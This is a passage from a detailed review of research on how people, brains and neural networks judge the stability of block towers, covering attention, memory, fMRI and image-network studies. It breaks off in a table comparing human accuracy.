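In *Seeing stability*, Firestone and Scholl (2016) found that instability guides selective attention, the favouring of some parts of a scene over others. Yang and Wolfe (2020) investigated whether instability can guide attention before people have examined the objects one by one. They used visual search, in which people look for one odd item among many. If adding items hardly slows people down, the search is efficient, which suggests that the odd item attracts attention by itself.

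In Yang and Wolfe's first experiment, people found a less stable object among more stable ones more efficiently than the reverse. But unstable objects usually tilt, and even a tilted line stands out among upright ones. When Yang and Wolfe removed the difference in tilt, search remained efficient but the advantage for unstable targets disappeared. In a third experiment, they varied tilt and apparent stability independently, and stability had an effect of its own. Stability also had an effect in a fourth experiment, which used different pictures with no orientation cue, but people searched inefficiently for both stable and unstable targets. A control experiment showed that the geometry of the pictures didn't explain this effect. Yang and Wolfe conclude that, on balance, instability helps guide attention. The later experiments suggest a weaker influence than the first, because an inefficient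 search usually means that people had to inspect items before they knew which one was unstable.

According to Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, some researchers argue that people perceive stability too quickly to be using simulation, so they must rely on a simpler visual process. In *When it all falls down*, Mitko and Fischer suggest a compromise, in which a mental physics engine trains a fast visual process that can then judge towers without a full simulation each time. A quick response to instability would then fit both accounts.

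In *Unconscious intuitive physics*, Wong, Shah and Scholl (2024) tested whether people process stability before they are aware of a tower. They showed the tower to one eye and a changing pattern to the other, which keeps the tower out of awareness for a while. Participants reported when they first saw anything other than the pattern, and did so sooner for unstable towers. The difference remained when the towers in a pair had the same overall outline and differed only in the sideways position of one block. This rules out height and width as explanations, but moving a block also changes how well it lines up with its neighbours, and people may have responded to that instead. The difference could also arise after the tower has become partly visible.

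Sankar, Beck and Uddenberg (2026), in *Does physical stability facilitate visual detection?*, looked for an advantage for stable towers. Earlier research suggests that people detect images sooner when the images match their visual expectations, so if those expectations include stability, people should need a shorter exposure to detect stable towers. Participants briefly saw either a tower or a scramble of blocks that could float or overlap, and said which it was. The program adjusted the exposure time to each person's performance. In the preliminary results, people didn't need less time for stable towers. However, people can recognize a scramble by spotting a floating block, without considering stability, so the task may not be sensitive to stability. The result doesn't contradict the 2024 study, which found an advantage for unstable towers.

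Experiments with other objects also suggest that instability attracts attention. Kryven, Croom and colleagues (2019), in *Look out, its going to fall!*, had people track several moving objects in scenes with items such as an open laptop. People tracked less accurately when the laptop was about to fall off a table, even if they hadn't noticed this. Yucer, Clement and Pratt (2024), in *Object Stability, Attention, and Temporal Order Judgments*, showed people a stable and an unstable object in quick succession and asked which had appeared first. Stability affected the answers for some everyday objects and for objects they had never seen before, so novelty alone doesn't explain the effect. Turning an ottoman upside down, which left it just as stable, didn't affect the answers.

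### Rebuilding a tower from memory

Uddenberg and colleagues studied how stability affects visual working memory, which holds what a person has just seen. Participants saw a tower for one second and then an empty room for another second. The tower's blocks then reappeared spread along the floor, and participants dragged them with the mouse to rebuild it. Released blocks dropped straight down and stayed where they landed, so participants could build towers that would fall in real life. The instructions never mentioned stability.

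The blocks were three times as long as they were wide, and a program stacked them at random, flat or on end, so that each block was locally stable. To compare the stability of the original and rebuilt towers, the researchers ran both in a physics engine for ten simulated seconds and counted the blocks that moved more than half a block's width. A higher count meant a less stable tower. In the first experiment, 100 people each rebuilt two towers of six blocks, and in the second, another 100 did the same with four blocks.

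| Original towers | Rebuilt as more stable | Equally stable | Less stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 unstable, six blocks | 36 | 11 | 9 |
| 144 stable, six blocks | not possible | 98 | 46 |
| 32 unstable, four blocks | 18 | 13 | 1 |
| 168 stable, four blocks | not possible | 134 | 34 |

When people rebuilt unstable six-block towers from memory, their versions were more stable than the originals four times as often as they were less stable. On average, 2.2 fewer blocks moved in the rebuilt six-block towers than in the originals, and 1.3 fewer in the rebuilt four-block towers. The fallen blocks also travelled less far and ended up less spread out. People might have forgotten the six-block towers and guessed, since six blocks exceed common estimates of what working memory can hold. The second experiment therefore used four blocks, which should fit, and the effect remained.

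Uddenberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would remember precarious towers as even more precarious. Instability attracts attention, and people often exaggerate striking features in memory. They also recognise a caricature of a known face more easily than an accurate picture.

The researchers then checked three simpler explanations for the result. Many rebuilt towers were still unstable, only less so than the originals, whereas people who were merely reluctant to build towers that fall should have made them completely stable. The effect also remained among the most accurate copies, judged by how well the outlines of the original and the copy overlapped, though it should have disappeared there if people were inventing new towers. Finally, it remained among copies whose blocks were no better aligned than those in the originals, so people weren't simply making the towers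 neater.

That leaves three explanations that the researchers take seriously:

- People may have an urge to repair a precarious arrangement, as someone might straighten a leaning stack of coins on a desk.
- Memory for single blocks may drift towards a general impression of the whole set. Since every block was locally stable, this would make each one seem better supported.
- People may expect objects to be stable, and fill in uncertain details to fit. Such an expectation is known as a prior, and it would work without any conscious belief about the tower.

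People tended to make unstable towers more stable when they rebuilt them, but they also made some stable towers less stable, so the towers did not become more stable overall. Among the six-block towers, people rebuilt 46 stable ones as unstable, and at least 20 unstable ones stayed unstable (11 were equally stable and 9 were less stable). The rebuilt set therefore contained at least 66 unstable towers, compared with 56 in the original set. With four blocks, the number rose from 32 to at least 48.

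Ordinary errors of memory could produce part of this pattern. A tower that loses most of its blocks can't get much worse, so changes are more likely to improve it, while a completely stable tower can only get worse. Uddenberg and colleagues tested whether the three outcomes for unstable towers were equally common, but unbiased errors wouldn't necessarily produce equal numbers. However, the staircase calculations showed that random shifts don't often make a falling tower stable. A better comparison would use a computer to shift the blocks of each original tower at random, by about as much as participants misplaced them, and count how many towers become more stable. If people improve more towers than the computer does, memory is biased towards stability.

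### Stable in memory, but expected to fall

When asked directly, people often say that a tower will fall when it would stay standing, even though they tend to remember towers as more stable than they were. Both biases can occur because a tower rebuilt from memory shows only a person's best guess at where the blocks were, while a stability judgment also depends on how far off that guess might be and on any pushes the person imagines.

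The three-cube staircases show how both biases can occur together. Suppose someone sees the staircase with shifts of 0.367, which falls, but remembers shifts of 0.3. The remembered staircase would stand, so the person remembers the tower as more stable than it was. But with the position errors used earlier, a staircase with shifts of 0.3 falls in 56% of simulated runs. The same person could therefore rebuild a tower that stands and still expect it to fall.

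When people rebuilt stable six-block towers from memory, about a third of the rebuilt towers were unstable. This is consistent with the direct judgments, because someone who remembered a stable tower as unstable would have good reason to predict a collapse. However, participants in most of the judgment experiments saw the towers for longer than one second, so they may not have made errors this large.

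Shah, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Perceiving precarity (beyond instability) in block towers*, showed people two pictures of a tower, one after the other, and asked whether anything had changed. Every tower was stable, but on some trials one block moved to a position that made the tower easier to knock over, and on others the same block moved to a position that made the tower harder to knock over. People were far better at noticing the changes that made the tower safer, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

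The result makes more sense if people remember stable towers as a little less stable than they were, since many of the rebuilt towers were also less stable. If people remembered every tower as steadier than it was, a safer second picture would look more like their memory of the first, and the change should be harder to notice. Shah and colleagues consider another explanation, that people perceive how someone built the tower. In support of this idea, Wong, Shah and Scholl (2025) report in *Seeing from the ground up* that people tend to see stacked blocks as appearing from the bottom up, but not when the blocks seem to lie flat.

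### Why some people predict better than others

If people predict falls with a specialised mental system, some people should be consistently better at it than others, for reasons that general abilities don't explain. Mitko and Fischer tested this in 2020 with 100 online participants, who predicted which side most of a falling tower's blocks would land on. The participants also took two spatial tests, one in which they imagined unfolding a sheet of paper with holes punched in it and one in which they matched rotated shapes. Two more tests measured working memory for positions and for letters.

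Tower scores correlated at 0.29 with scores on paper folding and 0.26 with scores on mental rotation, both tests of spatial ability. The average of the two spatial scores correlated at 0.31 with tower scores, so spatial ability accounts for about 10% of the variation between people. People's scores on one half of the towers correlated at 0.50 with their scores on the other half, which implies that about two-thirds of the variation in full scores is reliable and the rest is chance. Spatial ability accounts for only about a seventh of the reliable part. The two halves still correlated at 0.46 after the researchers removed the contributions of spatial ability and working memory.

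Earlier research had suggested a closer connection, since people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs spatial processing, also have marked difficulty predicting how towers fall. Both abilities can therefore be impaired together, even though they varied fairly independently among the participants in this study. Mitko and Fischer also left out towers that most pilot observers misjudged, so the scores don't measure how well each participant avoids common mistakes.

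Tower scores had no reliable correlation with either memory test (−0.04 for positions and −0.10 for letters). This is surprising if people simulate every block, since each tower had 11 to 21 blocks. The researchers suggest that people may judge the tower as a whole or follow only a few critical blocks, which would reduce the load on memory.

In *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023), Mitko and colleagues asked whether people who are good at towers are also good at other physical predictions. About 70 people did the tower task and four others:

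- judging whether a disc that had bounced around out of sight reappeared in the right place
- working out from a collision which of two bowling balls was heavier
- judging from videos of someone lifting two canisters which was heavier
- predicting whether a ball rolling down a ramp would knock an object off a platform

People's results on the tower task correlated with their results on the other tasks at 0.51 for the discs, 0.27 for the bowling balls, 0.52 for the canisters and 0.38 for the ramp. These are ordinary correlations, converted from the paper's transformed scores. The researchers used factor analysis to look for a single underlying score that could explain why people who do well on one task tend to do well on the others. This score accounted for 32% of the variation in tower results that they hadn't used to calculate it, which is about as much as any score could explain, given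 how much chance affected the results.

A common factor can also appear because some participants are more intelligent or try harder. In a second experiment, 80 people took a 20-minute version of the five tasks, along with tests of mental rotation and spatial working memory. Reliable differences remained after Mitko and colleagues controlled for both tests. In a third experiment, they used the short version to predict how well 219 people could judge whether household objects would stay put on a ramp, a task that wasn't in the original set. The correlation was 0.34, and it fell to 0.25 after they controlled for mental rotation and face memory. Face memory is a useful control because people who put in little effort should do badly on that test too. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

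The researchers leave open whether the shared ability consists of simulation, rules or a mixture. Their laboratory had earlier found almost no correlation between how well people do on intuitive physics tasks and how vividly they form mental images. If people do simulate falls, they apparently don't need to picture the collapse clearly.

### Brain regions involved in predicting a fall

Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016), in *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, looked for brain regions that people use to predict physical events. Twelve people watched videos of unstable towers made of blue, yellow and white blocks while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. For some videos they predicted whether more blocks would land on the red or the green side of the floor. For others they judged whether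 the tower had more blue or more yellow blocks. Both tasks used the same videos and were equally difficult, so neither the images nor the effort could explain a difference in brain activity.

Eleven regions responded at least twice as strongly to the physical task as to the colour task. But only the physical task required people to imagine the future and pay attention to where each block was. A second experiment addressed this problem with two moving dots that either bounced off each other like billiard balls or seemed to interact socially. One dot became invisible for two seconds, and participants judged whether it reappeared in a plausible place. Both versions required people to predict a path, but only five of the eleven regions responded more to the physical one. Four of these lie in the upper part of the parietal lobe and in frontal areas involved in planning movement, on both sides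 of the brain. The fifth is also in the parietal lobe, on the left side.

Fischer and colleagues called these regions a possible "physics engine" in the brain, but they didn't find that the regions handle only physics. The regions overlap with areas that people use to plan actions and handle tools, and with the "multiple demand" system, which is active during many kinds of difficult tasks.

Later studies used the tower task to locate these regions in each participant, then studied the regions with other tests. *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain* (2019) reports that activity in these regions carries information about an object's mass, regardless of the kind of event that reveals it. *Precise functional connections between the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and areas recruited for physical inference* (2022) links them to a region that helps people select what matters for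 a planned action.

Pramod and colleagues used the same approach to study stability. They used towers to locate the brain regions, then showed 13 people photographs of objects and of people in stable or unstable positions. A third set showed people with dangerous or harmless animals, to check whether the regions respond to danger in general. Participants only had to notice when a picture appeared twice in a row, not judge stability.

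The researchers then tried to tell from the brain activity whether people were seeing a stable or an unstable scene. A scanner measures activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain, and each kind of picture produces a pattern of stronger and weaker responses across them. If a region's patterns for two sets of unstable scenes resemble each other more than they resemble its patterns for stable scenes, the region carries information about stability. Both the physics regions and the ventral visual pathway, which people use to recognise objects, showed this similarity when the researchers compared scenes of objects with other scenes of objects, or scenes of people with other scenes of people.

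Only the physics regions showed similar activity patterns for unstable objects and people losing their balance. These scenes look very different, so visual details such as a tilted edge can't easily explain the similarity. The patterns didn't carry over to people in danger from animals. An image-recognition network failed to transfer what it had learned about stability from one kind of scene to another.

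### What the scans show about simulation

Decoding shows that a region's activity differs between stable and unstable scenes, but not how the brain told them apart. The information could come from a simulation, a centre-of-mass calculation or a learned pattern that applies to many kinds of scenes. The region might also receive the answer from elsewhere in the brain. The failure of the ventral pathway and the network is evidence against only the kind of pattern recognition that is enough for naming objects. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained extensively on realistic pictures of stability might do better.

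The researchers also looked for more direct evidence of simulation. An unstable scene should involve more imagined motion than a stable one, so a region that simulates should be more active. The physics regions responded more strongly to unstable objects and people, but not to people in danger from animals. Participants rated the unstable or dangerous pictures as more interesting in all three sets, so interest alone can't explain why the effect appeared in only two. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. The group was small because the pandemic cut the study short, and the differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.02 for objects and 0.04 for people).

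The stronger response is difficult to interpret for two reasons. Pramod and colleagues used "unstable" to mean scenes that would change dramatically after a nudge or a puff of wind, not scenes that were already bound to collapse. A simulation without disturbances would leave many of them standing, so participants would also have had to imagine a push. The regions also overlap with those for planning actions, so the extra activity could come from preparing to catch the object or steady the person.

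Other brain areas may also take part. Pramod and colleagues found that a visual area that processes motion responded more to all three kinds of unstable or dangerous scene, although nothing in the photographs moved. *Inferring occluded projectile motion changes connectivity within a visuo-fronto-parietal network* (2024) cites evidence that activity in early visual areas during physical prediction resembles activity during actual seeing. This would fit a simulation that includes some visual detail, even if people don't experience it vividly.

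*Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*, a symposium at the Vision Sciences Society, lists as open questions what the regions compute and whether people need them for physical reasoning. Researchers could test whether people need a region by briefly disrupting it with magnetic pulses while they do Fischer and colleagues' two tasks. If the region is needed for physical prediction, people should get worse at predicting where the blocks land but not at comparing the colours. To learn more about what the regions compute, researchers could scan people as they watch towers that are equally certain to fall but lose different numbers of blocks. A region that simulates the collapse should respond more when more blocks fall, whereas one that only detects instability should respond equally to all the towers.

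## Neural networks trained on pictures of towers

A neural network needs thousands of labelled pictures to learn from, far more than the few dozen towers psychologists need for an experiment. The physics engines that label towers for psychologists can easily produce these pictures. In 2016, two groups used such engines to make pictures for training networks to predict whether a tower would fall. Lerer and colleagues worked at Facebook AI Research, Li and colleagues mainly at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany, and their papers appeared within days of each other. Both groups wanted a network to judge a tower directly from a picture, without running a simulation for each judgment as the IPE model does. Better image networks have long since replaced theirs, but researchers still use some of the tests.

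A network can predict accurately whether a tower will fall by learning a rule, such as the centre-of-mass rule, which holds for a column of any height or appearance. It can also be accurate by learning a picture statistic, a pattern such as a ragged outline that correlates with the right answer in the training pictures but isn't the reason for it. Testing on new pictures from the same generator can't show which of these the network learned, because the statistic still holds there. Researchers therefore change the number of blocks, their shapes or the look of the scene. If accuracy then drops, the network may have relied on a statistic, but it may also have located the blocks incorrectly.

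### PhysNet and the wooden towers

Lerer and colleagues generated 180,000 towers of two, three or four coloured cubes, and half of the towers fell. They varied the camera position, background and lighting at random and set aside 12,288 towers for testing.

They also built 493 towers by hand from four painted wooden cubes: 115 with two cubes, 139 with three and 239 with four. About as many were stable as unstable. They held a white pole against the top cube, lifted the pole quickly and filmed what happened. Only the unstable towers needed the pole, but they used it for the stable ones too, so that people and networks training on the pictures couldn't learn to predict a fall from the presence of the pole.

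Their main network, PhysNet, starts with a 34-layer image network already trained to classify photographs. This part reduces the picture to a 7 × 7 grid of numerical descriptions. PhysNet then gives two outputs:

- **Will it fall?** A single number between 0 and 1, the probability of a fall.
- **Where will the blocks go?** Maps of 56 × 56 pixels for 0, 1, 2 and 4 seconds after release. For each pixel, the network gives the probabilities that it will show the red, green, blue or yellow cube or the background.

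Each answer the network gives in training has a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct outcome. The penalty is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, which combines the penalties for the fall question and all the pixels.

PhysNet correctly judged 89.1% of the simulated test towers but only 66.7% of the wooden ones. GoogLeNet, an image network that Lerer and colleagues trained only to predict whether a tower would fall, scored 86.5% on the simulated towers and 69.0% on the wooden ones. With 493 wooden towers, each network's score on them has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between those two scores could be due to chance.

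The maps are harder to score. PhysNet's final maps overlapped with the blocks' true positions by 75.4% on average, but a prediction that nothing moves scores 72.0%, because half the towers stand. The pixel penalty is more informative, since PhysNet's average of 0.107 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.90 for the correct colour, compared with 0.61 for a guess based only on how common each colour is. The maps were blurred for many four-cube towers and most wooden ones, which means the network spread its predictions over many possible paths.

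To test transfer to unseen heights, Lerer and colleagues left one size of tower out of the training set.

| Network | Sizes in training | 2 cubes | 3 cubes | 4 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysNet | 2, 3 and 4 | 94.5% | 87.9% | 84.7% |
| PhysNet | 2 and 3 | 95.0% | 87.4% | 77.3% (unseen) |
| PhysNet | 2 and 4 | 93.5% | 84.5% (unseen) | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 2, 3 and 4 | 92.6% | 86.7% | 82.3% |
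| GoogLeNet | 2 and 3 | 93.7% | 85.9% | 71.3% (unseen) |
| GoogLeNet | 2 and 4 | 93.3% | 82.0% (unseen) | 79.5% |

Both networks lost more accuracy when the unseen towers were taller than any in training than when they were between two familiar heights. Lerer and colleagues argue that the losses are small enough to show that the networks use local features rather than memorising whole arrangements. That is fair, but the local feature need not be the centre-of-mass rule. A network that only compared neighbouring cubes could work on a tower of any height. It would be right about every two-cube tower but less accurate on taller ones, because it would miss collapses like that of the four-cube staircase.

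Lerer and colleagues also moved a soft grey patch across a picture, covering one part at a time, and recorded how the predicted probability of a fall changed. In one example, PhysNet's prediction changed only when the patch hid the unstable joint between the middle and top cubes. In another, the important region was a block that kept the tower from falling, which suggests that the network did more than compare neighbouring blocks. But these are single examples, and the researchers didn't count how often each pattern occurred.

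The clearest warning about picture statistics comes from comparing two versions of GoogLeNet, the standard one, which had earlier training on photographs, and one without it. Both scored 86.5% on simulated towers, but on wooden towers the standard version scored 69.0% and the other only 59.2%. The two versions must have used different information in the pictures, and the simulated test did not reveal this.

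Even the better networks did surprisingly badly on wooden towers of two cubes, where there is only one offset to judge. PhysNet predicted 66.1% of these correctly, compared with 94.5% in simulation. The wooden towers may have been closer to their tipping points, and the cubes were slightly uneven, so some outcomes may have depended on flaws that aren't visible in pictures. PhysNet also predicted that too many wooden towers would stand, which Lerer and colleagues attributed to physical differences between the real and simulated cubes.

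Ten people judged samples of the same pictures after practising on 50 towers with feedback. PhysNet was more accurate than the best of them on simulated towers and about as accurate as the average person on wooden ones. The comparison on simulated towers favours the network because it had trained on towers from the same engine. On the wooden towers, the network and the people both had to apply what they had learned elsewhere, although the people had had some practice with the test material.

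The share of people who predicted a fall correlated with PhysNet's probability at 0.69 for wooden towers and 0.45 for simulated ones. That share correlated less with the correct answers, at 0.60 and 0.41. If people and the network had agreed only because both were often right, their correlation with each other couldn't have exceeded people's correlation with the correct answers, so they must have had something else in common. They may have made some of the same mistakes or been more confident about the same easy towers.

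### Sixteen kinds of tower

Li and colleagues used fewer pictures but a wider range of towers, the 16 groups of 1,000 described earlier. They took VGG, a network already trained on photographs, trained it further on half of each group, and tested it on the other half.

*Visual Stability Prediction and Its Application to Manipulation* (Li, Leonardis and Fritz, 2016) compares the network with eight people on a sample of the test pictures. Each cell gives the people's accuracy, then the network's, in per cent.

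| Blocks | Equal sizes, one layer | Equal sizes, several layers | Unequal sizes, one layer | Unequal sizes, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.1 / 91.7 | 93.8 / 100.0 | 72.9 / 93.8 | 92.7 / 100.0 |
| 6 | 78.1 / 91.7 | 83.3 / 93.8 | 71.9 / 87.5 | 89.6 / 93.8 |
| 10 | 67.7 / 87.5 | 72.9 / 72.9 | 66.7 / 72.9 | 71.9 / 68.8 |
| 14 | 71.9 / 79.2 | 68.8 / 66.7 | 71.9 / 81.3 | 59.3 / 60.4 |

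The network scored higher than people in 13 cells, lower in two, and the same in one. Across all 16, it averaged 84% and people averaged 76%. Each percentage is based on so few answers that a ten-point gap in a single cell could easily be chance, but the overall pattern is more reliable.

People and the network both became less accurate as the number of blocks grew. People's average accuracy fell about 17 points, from 85% with four blocks to 68% with 14, while the network's fell about 24 points, from 96% to 72%. The network's accuracy fell more than people's in each of the four columns of Li and colleagues' table, although they concluded that it declines more slowly as towers get harder.

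On the full test set of 500 pictures per group, the network trained on all 16 groups correctly classified 82.4% of single-layer towers of 14 equal blocks but only 67.2% of those with several layers, where blocks hide one another. People's typical mistakes were different. Li and colleagues' examples include tall standing towers that people expected to fall and the network classified correctly, and towers with several layers that people judged correctly and the network didn't. The correlation between people's ratings and the network's predictions was moderate, between 0.44 and 0.66 depending on the number of blocks.

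Li and colleagues also tested whether training on small towers prepares a network for large ones. A network trained on towers of four and six blocks judged 69.9% of towers of 10 and 14 blocks correctly. A network trained on the large towers judged 86.9% of the small ones correctly, and they suggested that complicated towers teach a network richer features. But small towers are easier to judge whatever the training. The network trained on every group averaged 94.0% on small towers and 75.7% on large ones. Leaving the small towers out of training therefore lowered accuracy on them by about 7 points, and leaving out the large ones lowered it by about 6, so neither direction of transfer was clearly better. Some of each loss may also come from having half as many training pictures.

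For single-layer towers of 14 equal blocks, a network trained only on that group reached 71.2% accuracy, while the one trained on all the groups reached 82.4%. Li and colleagues see this as a sign of strong generalization. The second network may have learned something that applies to towers of every size, but its larger training set, 8,000 pictures instead of 500, could also explain the improvement.

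### ShapeStacks and curved supports

Groth and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, extended the task to other shapes. A little over half of their roughly 20,000 stacks contain only cubes, and the rest mix cuboids, cylinders and spheres. Each stack has two to six objects, and half the stacks of each height stand. The researchers rendered each simulated stack from 16 angles, producing about 311,000 pictures. They kept only stacks for which the centre-of-mass formula and the simulation gave the same result.

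In every unstable stack, exactly one joint fails, for one of two reasons:

- **Centre of mass.** The objects above the joint break the centre-of-mass rule.
- **Curved surface.** An object rests on a sphere or on a cylinder lying on its side. The contact area is too small to support anything.

Curved surfaces make part of the task easier. In this collection, a stack always falls if it has an object on top of a sphere or a cylinder lying on its side, wherever the objects are placed, so a network can recognise these stacks as unstable without judging balance. They make up half of the unstable mixed stacks. A network that spotted them and called everything else stable would classify 75% of the mixed stacks correctly, and about 62% of the whole test set.

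Groth and colleagues trained two image networks, the older AlexNet and the larger Inception v4, either on cubes or on the mixed shapes. They tested both on new simulated stacks of all kinds and on the wooden towers of Lerer and colleagues.

| Network | Training stacks | Simulated stacks | Wooden towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | cubes | 60.5% | 65.5% |
| AlexNet | mixed shapes | 58.8% | 52.5% |
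| Inception v4 | cubes | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Inception v4 | mixed shapes | 84.9% | 66.3% |
| Inception v4, first trained on photographs | cubes | 76.2% | 73.2% |
| Inception v4, first trained on photographs | mixed shapes | 84.9% | 64.9% |

AlexNet did no better on the simulated stacks than the shortcut would, but Inception v4 did far better. Groth and colleagues were surprised by how well Inception v4 classified stacks of all the shapes after training on cubes alone, and took its 77.7% accuracy as a sign that it had learned the centre-of-mass principle. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 53% of the test pictures show only cubes. If the network classified 90% of those correctly, it needed only 64% accuracy on the mixed stacks to reach 77.7% overall.

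The results on the wooden towers suggest that the networks relied on picture statistics rather than the centre-of-mass rule. These towers contain only cubes, and both networks judged them better after training on cubes than after training on mixed shapes, by more than 8 points for Inception v4. The centre-of-mass rule is the same for both kinds of stack, so a network that had learned it from mixed shapes should have judged the cubes almost as well as one trained on cubes.

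Earlier training on photographs gave Inception v4 no advantage on the wooden towers, although it had raised GoogLeNet's score by almost 10 points. Groth and colleagues attribute this to the variety of their pictures, in which colours, textures, proportions and framing all changed. Their best result on the wooden towers, 74.7%, was 8 points above PhysNet's. *Learning to See Physics via Visual De-animation* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2017) reported a similar score, 75%, with a very different method, which reconstructs the scene from the picture and then runs a physics engine.

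Groth and colleagues had marked the object responsible for each collapse, so they could measure how often their network relied on the relevant part of a picture, which PhysNet's grey-patch pictures had only illustrated. They blurred one part of a picture at a time to find the spot that most affected the network's answer. In 79.9% of unstable stacks, this spot lay in the region around the responsible object and the first object to fall. The region is large, so a random point on the tower would land in it 59.0% of the time. The spot was on the responsible object itself in 38.9% of cases, compared with 19.3% expected by chance. This happened in 52.1% of collapses caused by curved surfaces and 32.7% of centre-of-mass failures. The network therefore relied on relevant parts of the picture more than chance would predict, most clearly for curved surfaces, where shape alone gives the answer.

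### From judging towers to building them

Li and colleagues used their network to guide a robot that placed one more block on a real single-layer structure. In a pilot test, the network trained on ordinary simulated pictures did no better than guessing on real ones. They then reduced both kinds of picture to silhouettes, with the structure in one colour and the background in another, and trained again. The new network correctly classified 78.6% of 84 possible placements on six structures. The placements weren't selected so that half would be stable, so 50% isn't necessarily the right baseline. Even so, the improvement suggests that the original failure had more to do with texture and lighting than with physics, since the silhouettes added no information about how blocks fall.

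The robot placed blocks successfully on most of the structures. On one, the network classified every placement as unstable, and the robot didn't try any. A silhouette can be enough to apply the centre-of-mass rule. If the blocks form a single layer and are equally thick, the average position of the filled area above a joint is the combined centre of mass of everything above it. But a silhouette also shows height, width and lean, so the robot's success doesn't show whether the network used the centre of mass or these other features.

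Li and colleagues later pointed out that this method plans only one placement at a time and ignores collisions while the block is being moved into place. They trained a separate program to build a whole target shape, using trial and error in simulation.

Groth and colleagues used their network to build taller stacks in simulation. The program first ranked the objects by how well each would support the others, based on the network's stability scores for many pairs. The broad faces of cuboids ranked highest, followed by upright cylinders, while spheres ranked low. The program then tried positions for each object above the stack, moved towards those with higher scores, and set the object aside if no position scored as stable. Some stacks of cubes and cuboids reached 12 objects, twice the height of any stack in training.

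A builder can choose its own positions, so it only needs scores that are highest when an object sits near the middle. It doesn't have to predict whether a staircase close to its tipping point will stand. Training shapes also mattered for building. A network trained only on cubes built reasonable stacks of cubes but largely failed with varied shapes.

In a harder task, an unstable T-shaped structure was frozen in place, and the program had to add a counterweight that would keep it up once it was released. It succeeded in 76% of attempts with a cube, 94% with a cuboid, 72% with a cylinder and 98% with a sphere. Centring the new object on the one below wouldn't balance the structure, so comparing neighbouring objects can't explain the result. A preference for symmetrical outlines might explain it, because that would also favour placing the weight on the lighter side. Testing structures that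 look lopsided when they balance would help distinguish this preference from the centre-of-mass rule.

### Which pictures later tests reuse

The photographs of wooden towers that Lerer and colleagues used to test their networks are still used to test newer models. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023) used them to compare people with GPT-4V, an early vision-language model. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) used them to check whether models trained on synthetic towers can also judge real ones, and *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* did the same with 100 of the photographs. If a model judges about 60 of 100 towers correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is about 5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The towers are also short, and even a perfect score on those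 with two cubes wouldn't show that a model can combine the weight of several blocks.

Groth and colleagues offer their pictures and trained networks for download. Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, tested vision-language models on 888 of the ShapeStacks scenes. They also made a version that separates height from balance, which none of the three original studies did. They started with stacks of two cubes and replaced each cube with a column of two or three identical ones. The new stack is four or six cubes tall, but its upper half is off centre by the same distance as before. The correct answer under the centre-of-mass rule doesn't change, so a model that changes its answer is responding to height or some other feature of the picture.

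## Where people, simulators and networks disagree on hard towers

Almost any method of judging towers works on the clear cases, so average accuracy over a whole set can hide large differences between people and machines. In a canonical tower, appearance and actual stability agree by a clear margin. Examples are a straight column of three cubes, which stands, and a cube barely resting on another, which falls. A hard tower is either close to its tipping point or misleading, because it looks unstable but stands, or looks stable but falls.

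A tower can be hard to judge because it is close to tipping or because its appearance is misleading, and either can be true without the other. Two cubes offset by 0.49 widths are very close to tipping, and they look it. The four-cube staircase with shifts of 0.3 is further from its limit and will fall, but every cube seems well supported by the one below. Researchers can calculate how close a tower is to tipping from the block positions, but they also need a measure of how stable it looks. If they use people's own answers as that measure, people will be wrong about the misleading towers by definition. Two groups used a geometric cue instead.

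### When neighbouring blocks mislead

Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018) used local stability as the cue in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*. They generated 4,000 towers of four kinds and divided them into "easy" and "hard" sets.

| Is every block locally stable? | What the tower does | Set |
|---|---|---|
| yes | stands | easy |
| no | falls | easy |
| yes | falls, because the whole tower leans too far | hard |
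| no | stands, because blocks above act as a counterweight | hard |

Someone who compared only neighbouring blocks would be right about every easy tower and wrong about every hard one. The researchers trained Inception v4, the network that had done best on ShapeStacks, on different parts of this collection. After training on all four kinds of tower, it judged 98% of the easy towers and 94% of the hard ones correctly. After training on easy towers alone, it still judged about 98% of new easy towers correctly, but only 66% of the hard ones. Local stability and the true outcome always agree in the easy set, so the network could not learn from the labels which of the two to rely on. It must still have learned something about whole towers, because comparing only neighbours would have scored zero on the hard set.

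Training on hard towers alone gave an average accuracy of 51% across all four kinds of tower. Fuchs and colleagues describe this as random guessing, but it could also come from a network that had learned the reversed rule, "if every block looks supported, the tower falls". Such a network would be right about all the hard towers and wrong about all the easy ones, for an average of 50%.

The researchers reduced these mistakes without changing the design of the main network. They attached a small second network, the "stethoscope" of the title, to predict local stability from the main network's internal values, and they trained the main network to make that prediction harder. Accuracy on hard towers rose from 66% to 88%. The main network still learned the outcomes of easy towers only, but the stethoscope was trained on pictures of hard towers labelled for local stability. In the experiment with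 hard towers alone, they trained the network to identify the failing joint as well, and its average accuracy rose from 51% to 90%. How a network fails on hard towers therefore depends heavily on what it was trained to do. The study included no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people make the same mistakes.

### People expect standing towers to fall

Zhang and colleagues tested people, the IPE model and neural networks on the same towers. Their first experiment used 1,000 pictures of four-cube columns, about half of which stood. They divided the pictures into groups of ten and collected 80 online responses for each group. The networks were LeNet, a small network designed to read handwritten digits, and the larger AlexNet. They trained AlexNet both from scratch and starting from a version already trained on photographs. Each network learned from 200,000 labelled pictures of other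 towers.

| Judge | Standing towers correct | Falling towers correct | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.0% | 92.9% | 65.5% |
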